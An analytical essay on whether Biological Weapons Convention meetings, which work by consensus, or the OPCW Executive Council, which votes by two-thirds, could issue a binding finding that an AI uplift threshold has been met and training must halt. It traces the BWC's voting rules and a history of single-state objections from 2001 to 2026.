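# Consensus in the Biological Weapons Convention and voting in the OPCW Executive Council: could either produce a finding that halts AI training?

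## What would have to be decided, and which bodies would decide it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention are treaties that outlaw biological and chemical weapons, and almost every country has joined both. BWC meetings work by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a decision. The chemical treaty has a permanent organisation in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 41-member Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds vote.

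The difference matters for AI governance. Suppose governments agreed to stop training more powerful AI models once a certain danger had become real. Somebody would have to declare that the danger had become real, and any government whose companies were doing the training would have to accept the declaration and act on it. Help with making biological weapons is an obvious candidate for such a danger. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a BWC meeting in Geneva that AI and other new tools "are making the destructive capability of biology more accessible", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (2026). Governments already have two treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, each with its own institutions. Could either set of institutions make such a declaration and get governments to act on it?

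### What the treaties forbid

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its states parties (the countries that have joined it) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of kinds, or in amounts, that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether an agent is allowed depends on its type, its quantity and above all its purpose, not on a list of forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for using such agents in hostilities. States parties must destroy any stocks or turn them to peaceful ends, must not help anyone else to acquire such weapons, and must prevent the forbidden work on their own territory. Article I does not mention use, but later conferences of the parties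 agreed that use violates it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Under Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. The treaty also bans their transfer and use, and requires states that hold them to destroy them. As in the BWC, what counts as a weapon depends largely on purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are weapons unless they are held for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in amounts that fit it, so a waterworks may lawfully keep chlorine. The CWC differs greatly from the BWC in how compliance is checked, because states must declare relevant chemicals and facilities to the OPCW and receive international inspectors.

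### Who acts under each treaty

The BWC had 189 states parties in September 2025, and four more countries had signed but not ratified it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). All five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, are parties.

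The Biological Weapons Convention's main decision-making meeting is the Review Conference, which the states parties hold about every five years. The ninth took place in 2022 and the tenth is due in 2027. Between the two, the parties have been meeting in Geneva for three days each year to manage budgets and the work programme. The 2022 conference also set up a Working Group, open to every state party, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, and gave it fifteen days a year. Its seven subjects include scientific developments, compliance and verification. The group must adopt a report by consensus and send it to the states parties, who decide whether to act on it. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, the group had five negotiating days left after August 2026, from 7 to 11 December.

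The BWC's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, has four posts. It sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and mostly organises meetings and handles paperwork, including the yearly forms on which states describe their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The BWC has no inspectors. In his introduction to the treaty, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) contrasts this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of the same period, which could rely on a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, for inspections. A BWC state party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. The BWC has no council of members that sits between meetings to take up the matter.

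Tuzmukhamedov also remarks that the whole BWC is barely half as long as one article of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That article, *Article VIII*, sets up the OPCW and divides its work among three organs. The OPCW has 193 member states, according to its *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*.

Every OPCW member state has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the organisation's principal organ, which meets every year. The Conference elects the Executive Council, adopts the budget, reviews compliance and can take measures against a state that breaks the treaty. The Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms and come from every region. It meets in regular sessions and as often as necessary in between. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. None of its staff may take instructions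 from any government.

The OPCW has a procedure for handling suspected violations. If inspectors have a doubt about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must inform the Council. The Council consults that state and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If that fails, the Council can recommend measures to the Conference. In grave and urgent cases, it must take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Of these steps, the BWC provides only for referral to the Security Council, which a state must make itself.

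### Halt conditions, uplift and findings

A halt condition is a fact, agreed in advance, that obliges the parties to stop specified AI training once it is established. States that would refuse to stop today because they doubt the danger might still promise to stop if the danger turned out to be real.

One example is uplift, the extra ability to make a biological or chemical weapon that a person gains from using an AI model. Only the extra ability counts, because much of the information is already in textbooks and on the internet. One way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same tasks, let one use the model and the other only ordinary sources, and compare the share of each group that succeeds. A treaty clause might read roughly like this: if access to a model at least doubles the share of untrained people who can complete a stated set of laboratory tasks, no party may allow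 the training of any more capable model.

Even with a clause this precise, governments could disagree about whether the volunteers were really untrained, whether results on harmless stand-in tasks are good enough evidence about weapons work, and whether to test the public version of the model or one without its safeguards. A government whose companies lead the field would lose most from a halt and would have strong reason to find fault with the test, while a rival that was behind might be quick to accept a weak result. If each state judged for itself, the ones that most needed to stop could conclude that the condition had not yet been met.

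A halt condition therefore needs a finding, which is a formal decision by an authorised body that a stated fact is established. The BWC already contains a small example in Article VII, which obliges states parties to assist a fellow member "if the Security Council decides" that a violation has exposed it to danger. Article XIII, the withdrawal clause, requires no such decision. A state may leave the treaty when it considers that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and though it must give notice and explain its reasons, nobody else has to agree. Without a finding, a halt condition would resemble Article XIII, because each government would decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

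No treaty now gives the BWC's meetings or the OPCW the task of deciding whether to halt AI training. The existing bans would cover a person who used an AI model to make a biological or chemical weapon, because they apply whatever the method of production. Neither treaty regulates the training of a general-purpose model, which happens several steps earlier. BWC Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons within its territory. On a broad reading, these could include halting a dangerous training run, but the article leaves each state to choose its own measures, so each would judge for itself whether a halt was necessary.

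The closest thing under discussion is a mechanism to review developments in science and technology for the BWC. Guterres complained in his December speech that the treaty has no permanent body to assess such developments, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. The Working Group's draft would create one, staffed by experts acting in their own capacity. They would report and advise, but the proposal would not let them order a halt to anything.

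States would therefore have to assign the task through a new agreement or by amending an existing one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, explains in its overview of the BWC that an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties has accepted it, and then only for the states that accept. A country with a large AI industry could avoid being bound by declining to accept the amendment.

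### Four tests for a deciding body

Whether either institution could do the job, if states did confer it, comes down to four tests.

- Authority over the question: an agreement must empower the body to decide whether the halt condition has been met. General concern with biological or chemical weapons is not enough, because a state that disliked the answer could reply that nobody had asked the body for one.
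- Access to evidence: the body must be able to obtain the facts that the condition turns on, from somebody other than the party with most to lose. For uplift that probably means tests on the model itself, and possibly on models that a company has not released.
- A decision within a useful time: the finding must come before developers have finished the training that it was meant to stop. A correct answer two years later would be of interest mainly to historians.
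- A legal duty that follows: once the body has made its finding, states must be under an obligation to halt the training, including training by private companies, which each state would have to compel through its own law. A recommendation, however strongly worded, fails this test.

The tests are separate, and a body has to pass all of them. Skilled inspectors do not help if they have no mandate to examine AI, and a quick vote achieves little if the state concerned may lawfully ignore the result. The voting rule, on which the two treaties differ, most directly affects the third test. It also affects the others, because governments must first agree to grant the authority and access and to accept the duty to comply.

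### Consensus and the two kinds of two-thirds

Consensus means that a meeting adopts a decision without a vote because no state present formally objects. A delegation may dislike parts of a text and stay silent, and Guthrie's reports for CBW Events describe agreement as possible so long as every delegation thinks the good in the package outweighs the bad. BWC meetings work this way in practice, whatever their written rules allow. The OPCW's Executive Council and its Conference of the States Parties count two-thirds majorities differently. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, which is 28 of 41, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The Conference tries for consensus first and, if that fails, needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, which leaves out abstentions and absences. If 24 of 41 states voted yes, 6 voted no and 11 abstained, the proposal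 would pass under the Conference's rule, with 24 of the 30 votes that count, but fail under the Council's rule, four votes short. Under consensus, any one of the six opponents could have stopped it.

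## Does the Biological Weapons Convention require consensus?

The BWC does not require consensus. Delegates to a Review Conference may vote on matters of substance once they have tried and failed to agree, and this has been true since the first conference in 1980. As far as the record shows, they have never held such a vote. States did not give this option to the two bodies they set up to negotiate improvements to the treaty, the Ad Hoc Group of 1995 and the present Working Group.

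### Rule 28, step by step

Rule 28 of the BWC Review Conference's *Rules of Procedure* treats procedural and substantive questions differently. Elections and procedural questions, such as whether to adjourn, need only a simple majority of those present and voting. Pearson and Sims (2002), in *Return to Geneva*, give the deliberately extreme example of a meeting of 85 states where 80 abstain and the other five decide by 3 to 2. If delegations disagree about whether a question is procedural, the President of the conference rules on it, and a simple majority can overturn the ruling.

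Matters of substance take longer:

1. Delegates must make every effort to reach consensus, and may not vote "until all efforts to achieve consensus have been exhausted".
2. If the matter still comes to a vote, the President puts the vote off for 48 hours and spends the time looking for a compromise, with help from the conference's steering group, the General Committee. The President must report back before the 48 hours are up.
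3. If there is still no agreement, the conference votes. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the representatives present and voting, and the states voting yes must also make up a majority of all the states participating in the conference.

According to the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), 137 states parties took part in the last BWC Review Conference, so a majority of participants was 69. The three hypothetical votes below show how the double threshold would work with that many participants.

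| Yes | No | Abstaining or absent | Yes as a share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 27 | 73% | Passes both tests |
| 80 | 41 | 16 | 66.1% | Fails: one vote short of two-thirds |
| 60 | 10 | 67 | 86% | Fails: nine short of a majority of participants |

In the third case only ten states oppose the proposal, but it fails because so many others abstain. Abstentions are ignored in the first test but count against the proposal in the second. Pearson and Sims expected a government facing defeat to exploit both tests, by collecting a "blocking third" of no votes or by organising a mass abstention, and to challenge the credentials of unfriendly delegations. Still, any of these tactics requires dozens of states, whereas under consensus a single state can block a proposal.

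The rule also delays voting. Besides the 48-hour wait, Rule 24 normally requires 24 hours between the circulation of a proposal and any discussion of it. Pearson and Sims calculated that a conference lasting one or two days could not vote on substantive questions, and that a two-week conference would have until its eighth working day to choose which questions to put to a vote. An objection on the final afternoon therefore comes too late for a vote, unless a majority agrees to adjourn and come back.

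The rules give consensus one advantage. Under Rule 27, a conference can reopen a decision it took by vote if two-thirds of those voting agree, but it can reopen a consensus decision only by consensus. A state that joins a consensus therefore gets some protection against the majority later changing its mind.

### Where the rule came from, and whether it survives

*Return to Geneva* (Sims 2002) traces the BWC's Rule 28 to a preparatory committee that met in Geneva in July 1979. The committee borrowed the rule when it adapted the rules of the 1975 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the 1977 review conference of the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor. It reported five changes, none of them to Rule 28.

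NPT review conferences still have the same rule, under the same number. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that the rule does not define when delegates have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The presiding officer therefore has a good deal of discretion over whether to allow a vote. NPT members have never used the rule to adopt a decision.

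The BWC almost certainly kept the rule at its latest Review Conference, in 2022. That conference adopted the rules of procedure that its preparatory committee had recommended. Its Final Document does not reprint them, but it cites Rule 44, on the attendance of non-members, with the same number and much the same content as in the older text. The changes it reveals concern matters such as the size of the General Committee. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), which publishes Guthrie's daily reports, described the 2022 rules as adjusted "to follow past practice". The best evidence is the mandate the conference gave the Working Group. The mandate applied the conference's rules to the group and added a separate sentence requiring consensus, which would have been pointless if those rules had already required it.

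However, each meeting has to adopt its rules afresh, and it can fail to do so. In December 2025 the annual gathering of BWC members could not agree to adopt the 2022 rules, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), which gives no reason. The meeting still went ahead and adopted its report by consensus. A Review Conference that failed to adopt rules would have no agreed rule for holding a substantive vote.

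### The bodies that gave up the vote

A special conference of BWC members created the Ad Hoc Group in 1994 to draft a legally binding agreement to strengthen the treaty. At its first session, in January 1995, the group replaced all six paragraphs of Rule 28 with a single provision, which Sims quotes: "the Conference shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus." After that, the group could not adopt a verification protocol by a two-thirds vote or any other majority.

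The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the BWC Working Group adopted the Review Conference's rules at its first session, but under its mandate the group "will conduct its work by consensus". The committee that prepared the 2022 conference also chose to work by consensus. Members are now arguing over whether the new bodies that the Working Group has proposed should require it too.

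These choices matter because a Review Conference lasts only about three weeks, so most of the detailed drafting has to happen elsewhere. If one state blocks a text in the Working Group, the text cannot reach the conference as an agreed recommendation. But the group's mandate does not stop a government from proposing the same text at the Review Conference, where Rule 28 would normally apply. Sims worked out such a plan twenty years before the Working Group existed.

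### Sims's case for voting as a last resort

The Fifth Review Conference adjourned in December 2001, after the United States proposed on the last afternoon to terminate the Ad Hoc Group, and was due to resume in November 2002. In April 2002, Nicholas Sims, an international relations scholar at the London School of Economics, still thought the conference should settle as much as possible by consensus. But he thought a vote would be better than adjourning again or ending without a Final Declaration, the document in which each Review Conference records its shared understanding of the treaty.

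Sims saw two uses for a vote. The more modest one was to save the declaration. Delegates had reportedly agreed on between 75% and 95% of the text before the adjournment. He suggested that they first reach consensus on everything except the section on future work, which the American proposal concerned, and then vote on that section alone.

The second use was a way round the Ad Hoc Group. The 1994 special conference had foreseen a second special conference to adopt the group's protocol, but only after the group had concluded its work. Since the group could conclude nothing without consensus, a single state could prevent the second conference from ever meeting. Sims proposed to go over the group's head:

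1. The Review Conference would decide, by two-thirds if necessary, to convene the second special conference on its own authority, which would override the condition set in 1994.
2. It would send that conference a draft protocol. This could be the compromise text by the Ad Hoc Group's chairman, or a version on which a preparatory committee had done more work.
3. The special conference would adopt the protocol, again by two-thirds if necessary and after the 48-hour wait.

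The third step depended on the special conference having a voting rule. Nobody had yet written the conference's rules, but Sims expected it to follow the first special conference in using the Review Conference's rules.

The plan is consistent with the rules, but it is less certain that it had enough votes. About 50 states had expressed broad support for the chairman's text in July 2001, with varying degrees of reservation. At the previous Review Conference, in 1996, 77 states took part, and if all of them had voted, a two-thirds majority would have been 52. By October 2002 Pearson and Sims counted some 78 like-minded states among the treaty's 145 members. That looks like a safer number, but it covered governments that wanted a stronger treaty in general, and not all of them would necessarily have voted for this protocol against American opposition.

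Sims considered three objections, and he and Graham Pearson of the University of Bradford returned to them in October. One was that voting is divisive and amounts to admitting failure. They replied that Rule 28 allows a vote only when the division is already plain and has continued through 48 hours of mediation. This seems right, although the prospect of a vote may make a majority less willing to compromise during those 48 hours.

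Some also worried that a vote in the BWC would encourage voting at NPT conferences. Sims called this speculative and saw no reason to sacrifice the BWC to fears about the NPT. Pearson and Sims added that different practices had developed under the two treaties, and that several NPT conferences had already ended without a declaration.

The strongest objection was that outvoting the United States might drive it further out of BWC diplomacy. Pearson and Sims accepted that a vote would alienate the US government of the day, but thought inaction would harm the treaty more. They also thought the United States had few ways to retaliate. The BWC had no permanent organisation whose budget it could cut, and other members could easily cover its share of the cost of meetings. It could leave the treaty on three months' notice, but they could not see what it would gain. A later American government might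 welcome a stronger treaty. Pearson and Sims also noted that the United States had itself pushed for votes at the OPCW that same year.

That answer works better for a declaration than for a protocol. If members had adopted a declaration over American objections, it would still have stated what most of them thought, and the United States could have accepted it later. A verification protocol applies only to the states that join it. Members could have adopted one under the two-thirds rule, but without the United States, the world's leading military power, it would have left a large gap in what inspectors could check.

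### Has anyone ever used it?

Sims records that the first four Review Conferences agreed their declarations without voting, and in October 2002 he and Pearson described the voting provision as "left unused for 23 years". The evidence for later years is less direct but also suggests that states relied on consensus. *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube*, an article published on the specialist disarmament website The Trench before the 2022 conference, stated that "consensus is the only option for moving forward". According to the article, delegates approve the final report on the last day, first paragraph by paragraph and then as a whole. If a state objects to a paragraph and nobody finds wording that it can accept, the others can save the report by deleting the paragraph.

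The 2022 conference did something similar on a larger scale. On its final day, it failed to reach consensus on a draft declaration and adopted a Final Document without it. Its record mentions no vote, and by then the 48-hour waiting period would have prolonged the conference. So there is no sign that a BWC Review Conference has ever put a matter of substance to a vote.

### The wider argument about consensus

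Diplomats do vote on disarmament elsewhere. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its 2025 session, according to Ebo and Prizeman. But the General Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations. When negotiating treaties and commitments, governments have generally preferred consensus even where the rules let them vote. Ebo and Prizeman review how consensus has worked for nuclear and conventional weapons, and most of what they report applies equally to biological weapons.

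The argument for consensus is that disarmament affects a state's own security, and governments are more likely to regard an outcome as legitimate, and to carry it out, if nobody has imposed it on them. Consensus also keeps militarily important states involved. A state that does not block a text can still record its reservations. Recently, some states have gone further and "dissociated" themselves from parts of a text they chose not to block, which preserves the consensus but leaves doubt about who has agreed to what.

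Critics, notably Mexico, reply that consensus has become a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for negotiating arms treaties, works strictly by consensus and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that other governments can hide behind the one that objects, so a veto can have more support than it appears to. When states do agree, they may do so by removing whatever anyone disliked.

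When consensus has failed, supporters of a treaty have sometimes taken the text to a body that votes. Australia brought the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty to the General Assembly in 1996 after the Conference on Disarmament could not adopt it. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference, and the General Assembly adopted it within weeks by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons negotiated from the start in a conference that could vote, which adopted their treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with no nuclear-armed state taking part.

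The nuclear ban is the clearest example of the limits of voting. A vote gave the majority a treaty that the nuclear powers would have blocked under consensus, but those powers did not join and kept their weapons. Ebo and Prizeman similarly distinguish between a humanitarian norm, which a majority may be able to establish, and measures on the possession of nuclear weapons, which need the consent of the states that have them.

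Voting once does not seem to end the practice of consensus, though opponents of a BWC vote feared it might. In 2018, after years of deciding by consensus, a UN conference on small arms voted on two paragraphs about ammunition. It then approved the whole document by 98 votes to none, and later meetings went back to consensus. Members of the nuclear ban treaty may vote at their meetings but have so far taken every decision by consensus.

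Ebo and Prizeman expect consensus to remain the norm and suggest using it more selectively. States might insist on it for measures they must carry out at home and accept a lower threshold for political declarations. They might also stop requiring it for procedural questions, so that one government could no longer block a discussion from starting. Rule 28 already permits a BWC Review Conference to try either idea.

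## What happened when a state objected at BWC meetings?

Since 2001, objections from one or a few governments have stopped or weakened most attempts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended the talks on a verification protocol in 2001, Iran cut back the results of two Review Conferences, and in 2024 Russia halted a plan to set up two new bodies ahead of schedule. The other members usually kept some of what had been proposed, but rarely the part the objector had opposed.

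### What the Ad Hoc Group had drafted

The protocol would have given the BWC the means of checking compliance that it had lacked since 1972. By the spring of 2001 the Ad Hoc Group had been meeting for six years. Its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had turned a draft full of rival wordings into a compromise text of about 200 pages, with four main elements:

- Declarations: every year, governments would have reported on their defence programmes against biological weapons, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites, such as vaccine plants and places that worked with listed dangerous agents.
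- Visits: international staff would have visited a random selection of the declared sites, to encourage governments to declare accurately. The host government would have decided how much the visitors saw.
- Investigations: a state that suspected another of breaking the treaty could have asked for a team to examine a suspicious outbreak or a particular facility, with stronger rights of access than on an ordinary visit.
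- An organisation: a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat would have run the system, much as they do at the OPCW.

BWC members were already supposed to exchange yearly forms, but many never sent them in. The protocol would have legally required declarations and made someone responsible for following up on them.

### The American rejection, July to December 2001

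About 50 states spoke broadly in favour of Tóth's text when the group met in July 2001. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not accept it and that redrafting would not help. Guthrie (2007) describes this in *A New Lease of Life* as a refusal to accept anything the group might produce.

The United States argued that visits to declared sites would catch nobody and might create false confidence, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, a weapons programme can be small, and a cheating government would leave it out of its declarations. The United States also feared that visitors would learn secrets about its biodefence work and its drug companies, and that the protocol would weaken the export controls that it and its allies placed on sensitive equipment.

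The objection about cheating is serious, but it does not show that the protocol would have been useless. In December 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) recalled that both the Ad Hoc Group and VEREX, an earlier group of government experts, had concluded that verification measures could help to give confidence in compliance. A protocol might have done that without catching every cheat. The American objections also conflicted with each other. Tóth's text protected secrets by letting the host limit a visit, but the more the host limited it, the less likely the visitors were to find anything wrong.

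After the American announcement, the negotiations stopped. The session ended on 17 August, and delegates could not agree even on a procedural report, the routine record of when a meeting took place and which papers it received. Sims calls this failure unprecedented in the history of the treaty. Because the group had given up voting, a majority could not adopt the report.

The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva three months later, with Tóth as its president. By the afternoon of the last day, Friday 7 December, delegates were close to agreement on the first eleven articles of the treaty and had acceptable wording for the last three. That left Article XII, on future reviews, where Tóth was still looking for a sentence about the Ad Hoc Group that everyone could accept. Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the United States tabled a replacement for the whole section:

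1. The treaty's members would meet every year from November 2002, to review progress on whatever measures the conference adopted and to consider new ones.
2. A group of experts could meet after each annual meeting, if that meeting agreed. It could report by consensus but could not negotiate.
3. The Ad Hoc Group and its mandate would be "hereby terminated and replaced" by these meetings.
4. The next Review Conference would take place in November 2006.

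The United States had not consulted any other member about this text, and Sims reports that it shocked and angered delegates. On the same day, American delegates pressed for the declaration to express "grave concern" about compliance, which was stronger than the wording the drafting committee had nearly agreed on. No time remained for the 48-hour wait required before a vote, and the conference adjourned for eleven months.

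Other governments kept asking for a binding agreement. Pearson and Sims record that at a summit in Madrid in May 2002, the European Union and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states declared that such an agreement was the best way to strengthen the treaty. But when the conference resumed in November, members agreed to a programme of annual meetings, without reviving the protocol or voting on it. Guthrie recalls that many people at the time saw the programme as a minimal effort.

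The outcome was close to the American proposal without its third point. Diplomats and experts met each year but did not negotiate. The conference did not terminate the Ad Hoc Group, whose mandate formally survives, but the group has not met since.

### The Review Conferences of 2006 to 2022

After that experience, the members prepared unusually early for the 2006 conference. They identified Masood Khan, a Pakistani ambassador, as its president about eighteen months ahead, and he spent much of that time consulting governments. During the conference he gave disputed subjects to small informal groups instead of a formal drafting committee. The delegates adopted a full Final Declaration and a new programme of annual meetings, and created the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's first permanent staff.

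They lost a set of "action plans", including one on the laws that states need to enforce the treaty at home and one on Article X, which gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Developing countries have generally cared most about Article X, and Western countries about enforcement. Iran also wanted to amend the treaty to explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. Every other state that spoke on the subject thought the text already did so, according to Guthrie, and Iran did not let the disagreement stop the declaration.

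The 2011 conference had more modest results. It kept the support unit and the annual meetings, and it set up a database to match offers of peaceful assistance with requests. Several governments wanted a larger support unit and annual meetings that could take decisions, but others resisted and neither was adopted. Guthrie (2025) reports in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* that some delegations have since complained that states underuse the database.

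In 2016 Iran did most to limit the outcome. It wanted to resume negotiations on a binding protocol and would not accept another programme of expert discussions in their place. The conference adopted a declaration and renewed the support unit, but it left the work programme to the following year's annual meeting, which agreed one in December 2017. Iran's objection delayed the work programme by a year but did not restart the protocol negotiations.

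Guthrie writes that Iran used the same tactics to weaken the outcome in 2022. Russia also made accusations against the United States and Ukraine that year. The conference ended without a declaration reviewing the treaty article by article, but it agreed to set up the Working Group. To reach that agreement, negotiators gradually cut the proposal for a body to review scientific developments to one short paragraph. In it, the conference stated the aim of creating such a body and left the Working Group to recommend how. In a matching paragraph, the conference promised a mechanism for peaceful cooperation under Article X, which Guthrie considers essential to the deal.

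### Russia and the Special Conference, December 2024

The two paragraphs caused trouble two years later. The Working Group's chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, did not want the science and cooperation mechanisms to wait for the next Review Conference in 2027, so he proposed that a Special Conference adopt them in 2025 while the group continued with its other subjects.

On the evening of 12 December 2024, the day before the session ended, Russia halted the closed-door talks while negotiators were still working on the details. According to Guthrie's *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), the dispute was about whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions applied to the paragraphs on the two mechanisms. In practice, according to Meyer, the group would have to finish every agenda item before anyone could set up either mechanism.

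Russia had some support for the general idea from Iran, which had insisted earlier in the session that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" (Guthrie, 2024). But the timetable that the group had adopted by consensus in March 2023 reserved days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. Guthrie (2024) concluded from this that members had expected to settle the basic details by then. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, also rejected Russia's reading of the text.

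The next morning Meyer gave a speech that Guthrie (2024), in *Fifth Session closure*, calls the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Meyer said that if states waited to finish everything, the mechanisms would at best "be born old". Nearly 40 speakers followed, and many expressed regret. By custom, delegates do not name a state that has objected in informal talks, so Belgium asked whether the objector would identify itself. Meyer then closed the meeting. Russia later claimed that it had raised its nameplate to speak before he did so. As in August 2001, the session ended without a procedural report.

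The majority could still seek a Special Conference. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that one would take place if most of the treaty's members asked for it, and France had a declaration ready for them to sign. The BWC then had 187 members, so 94 would have been enough. A paper that rejected Russia's interpretation had 39 sponsors, most of them European. More governments may have agreed with it, since Guthrie writes that the vast majority did not share Russia's view. The members never called the conference, and by August 2025 Guthrie thought it was probably too late for one to be useful.

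### Annual meetings without an agenda

Russia also kept the treaty's annual meetings from doing much. The meetings could not adopt their rules of procedure because Russia had objected since 2023 to how observers might take part (Guthrie, 2025, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*). Russia had also questioned the role of international organisations in the Working Group (Guthrie, 2024).

Without rules, the annual meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 could do little except set the next year's dates. In 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for 20 minutes to look for a compromise, but the talks lasted 90 minutes and failed. About a dozen delegations then spoke, none of them explicitly in support of Russia, and the meeting, planned for three days, closed on the first. By then, members had gone three years without properly discussing the budget, the support unit's annual report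 or efforts to get the remaining countries to join.

### The Working Group runs out of time

The week before that meeting, the Working Group had failed to finish its report, which the 2022 conference had encouraged it to complete by the end of 2025. Meyer brought a 29-page draft to the session that opened on 8 December, and delegates went through it paragraph by paragraph. They covered about a page and a half on the Wednesday. When the session closed on Friday evening, they had reached page 21 and agreed on about half the text.

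Meyer had tried to keep any one delegation from stopping the work. At Canada's suggestion, he refused any amendment that no second delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto," he said. The practice worked against both large and small objections. A German amendment failed on Tuesday because nobody else supported it. Germany brought it back on Wednesday with several supporters, but it failed again because Meyer would not reopen an agreed paragraph.

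The practice did not stop delegations from talking. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better report or wanted the time to run out. Iran repeatedly proposed changes that no other state had supported in earlier sessions. A state that uses up the time can get the same result as one that formally objects, without taking responsibility for it.

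Russia and Iran slowed the work, but other countries also had disagreements. The United States would no longer endorse a set of biosecurity guidelines for scientists that it had promoted in 2022. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund for peaceful cooperation, while South Africa explained that its financial rules made voluntary payments harder than fixed contributions. The question of who would pay would have remained unsettled even without Russia and Iran.

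### The 2026 sessions, and a dispute over consensus itself

The group added a session in February 2026, using days taken from its August session. Meyer's staff marked agreed text in green and text agreed only in informal talks in yellow. The share of the draft marked in either colour rose from about 60% to 75% in the week of the February session. According to CBW Events, it was 93.5% by the end of the August session.

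That percentage makes the negotiation look closer to success than it was, because it measures the amount of text, not its importance. Meyer warned in February that what remained might be the hardest part. Delegations could also reopen yellow passages. On the first morning in August, a delegation objected to turning the first one green, and others followed, though they had accepted the same wording in informal talks. Even green text is provisional, because a state that agreed to a paragraph has no duty to stand by it if the whole report fails.

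One unsettled question was whether the new bodies should also work by consensus. *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that some delegations maintained that multilateral diplomacy is based on consensus, while others worried that consensus, as BWC members traditionally practise it, lets any state veto progress. The answer could affect who leads the new science body and how it reports its conclusions. States also disagreed about whether the annual meeting could take substantive decisions or had to leave them to the Review Conference, held every five years.

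Guthrie noticed a few delegations making a concerted effort to reach consensus in December 2025, and wondered how many of them knew what their predecessors had said in 2001, when the United States was blocking progress. The objectors have changed over the years (Guthrie 2024), so a government that resents another's veto may later be glad to have its own. Oddly, the 2024 Russian Foreign Ministry statement that defended verification also welcomed the Working Group's efforts to strengthen the treaty, in the same month that Russia blocked the group's plan for a Special Conference.

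In August, Meyer set aside the dispute over consensus, the role of the annual meeting, and the long-running dispute over economic sanctions so that delegates could continue working on the rest. They finished the passage on the yearly forms after both Iran and the United States had asked for more time. They also completed most of a list of topics for a new group on compliance and verification, which would meet for twenty days a year.

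The United States was also an obstacle at times. It questioned the words "legally binding" in the verification passage. It was the only state to oppose accepting money from donors that were not treaty members, and the only one that declined to join a compromise on the regional balance of the science experts. But CBW Events identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the general direction of the report. The two countries' ministers had met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC.

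On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the work elsewhere, such as to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The report was still unfinished when the final session opened on 7 December 2026. The session was due to end on 11 December, and the annual meeting of 14 to 16 December was to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

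### Did the rule cause the failures?

The need for consensus gave each objector its power, but a vote would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

| What failed | Main objector | What a vote could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification protocol, 2001 | United States | Members could have adopted a text, but not made the United States join |
| Work programme, 2016 | Iran | Probably a year's delay avoided |
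| Annual meetings, 2023–2025 | Russia | Little, until members had adopted rules that allowed one |
| Special Conference on two mechanisms, planned for 2025 | Russia | Most of the loss avoided |
| Working Group report, 2025 | Russia and Iran, with other disputes | Faster agreement on a text, but not on who would pay |

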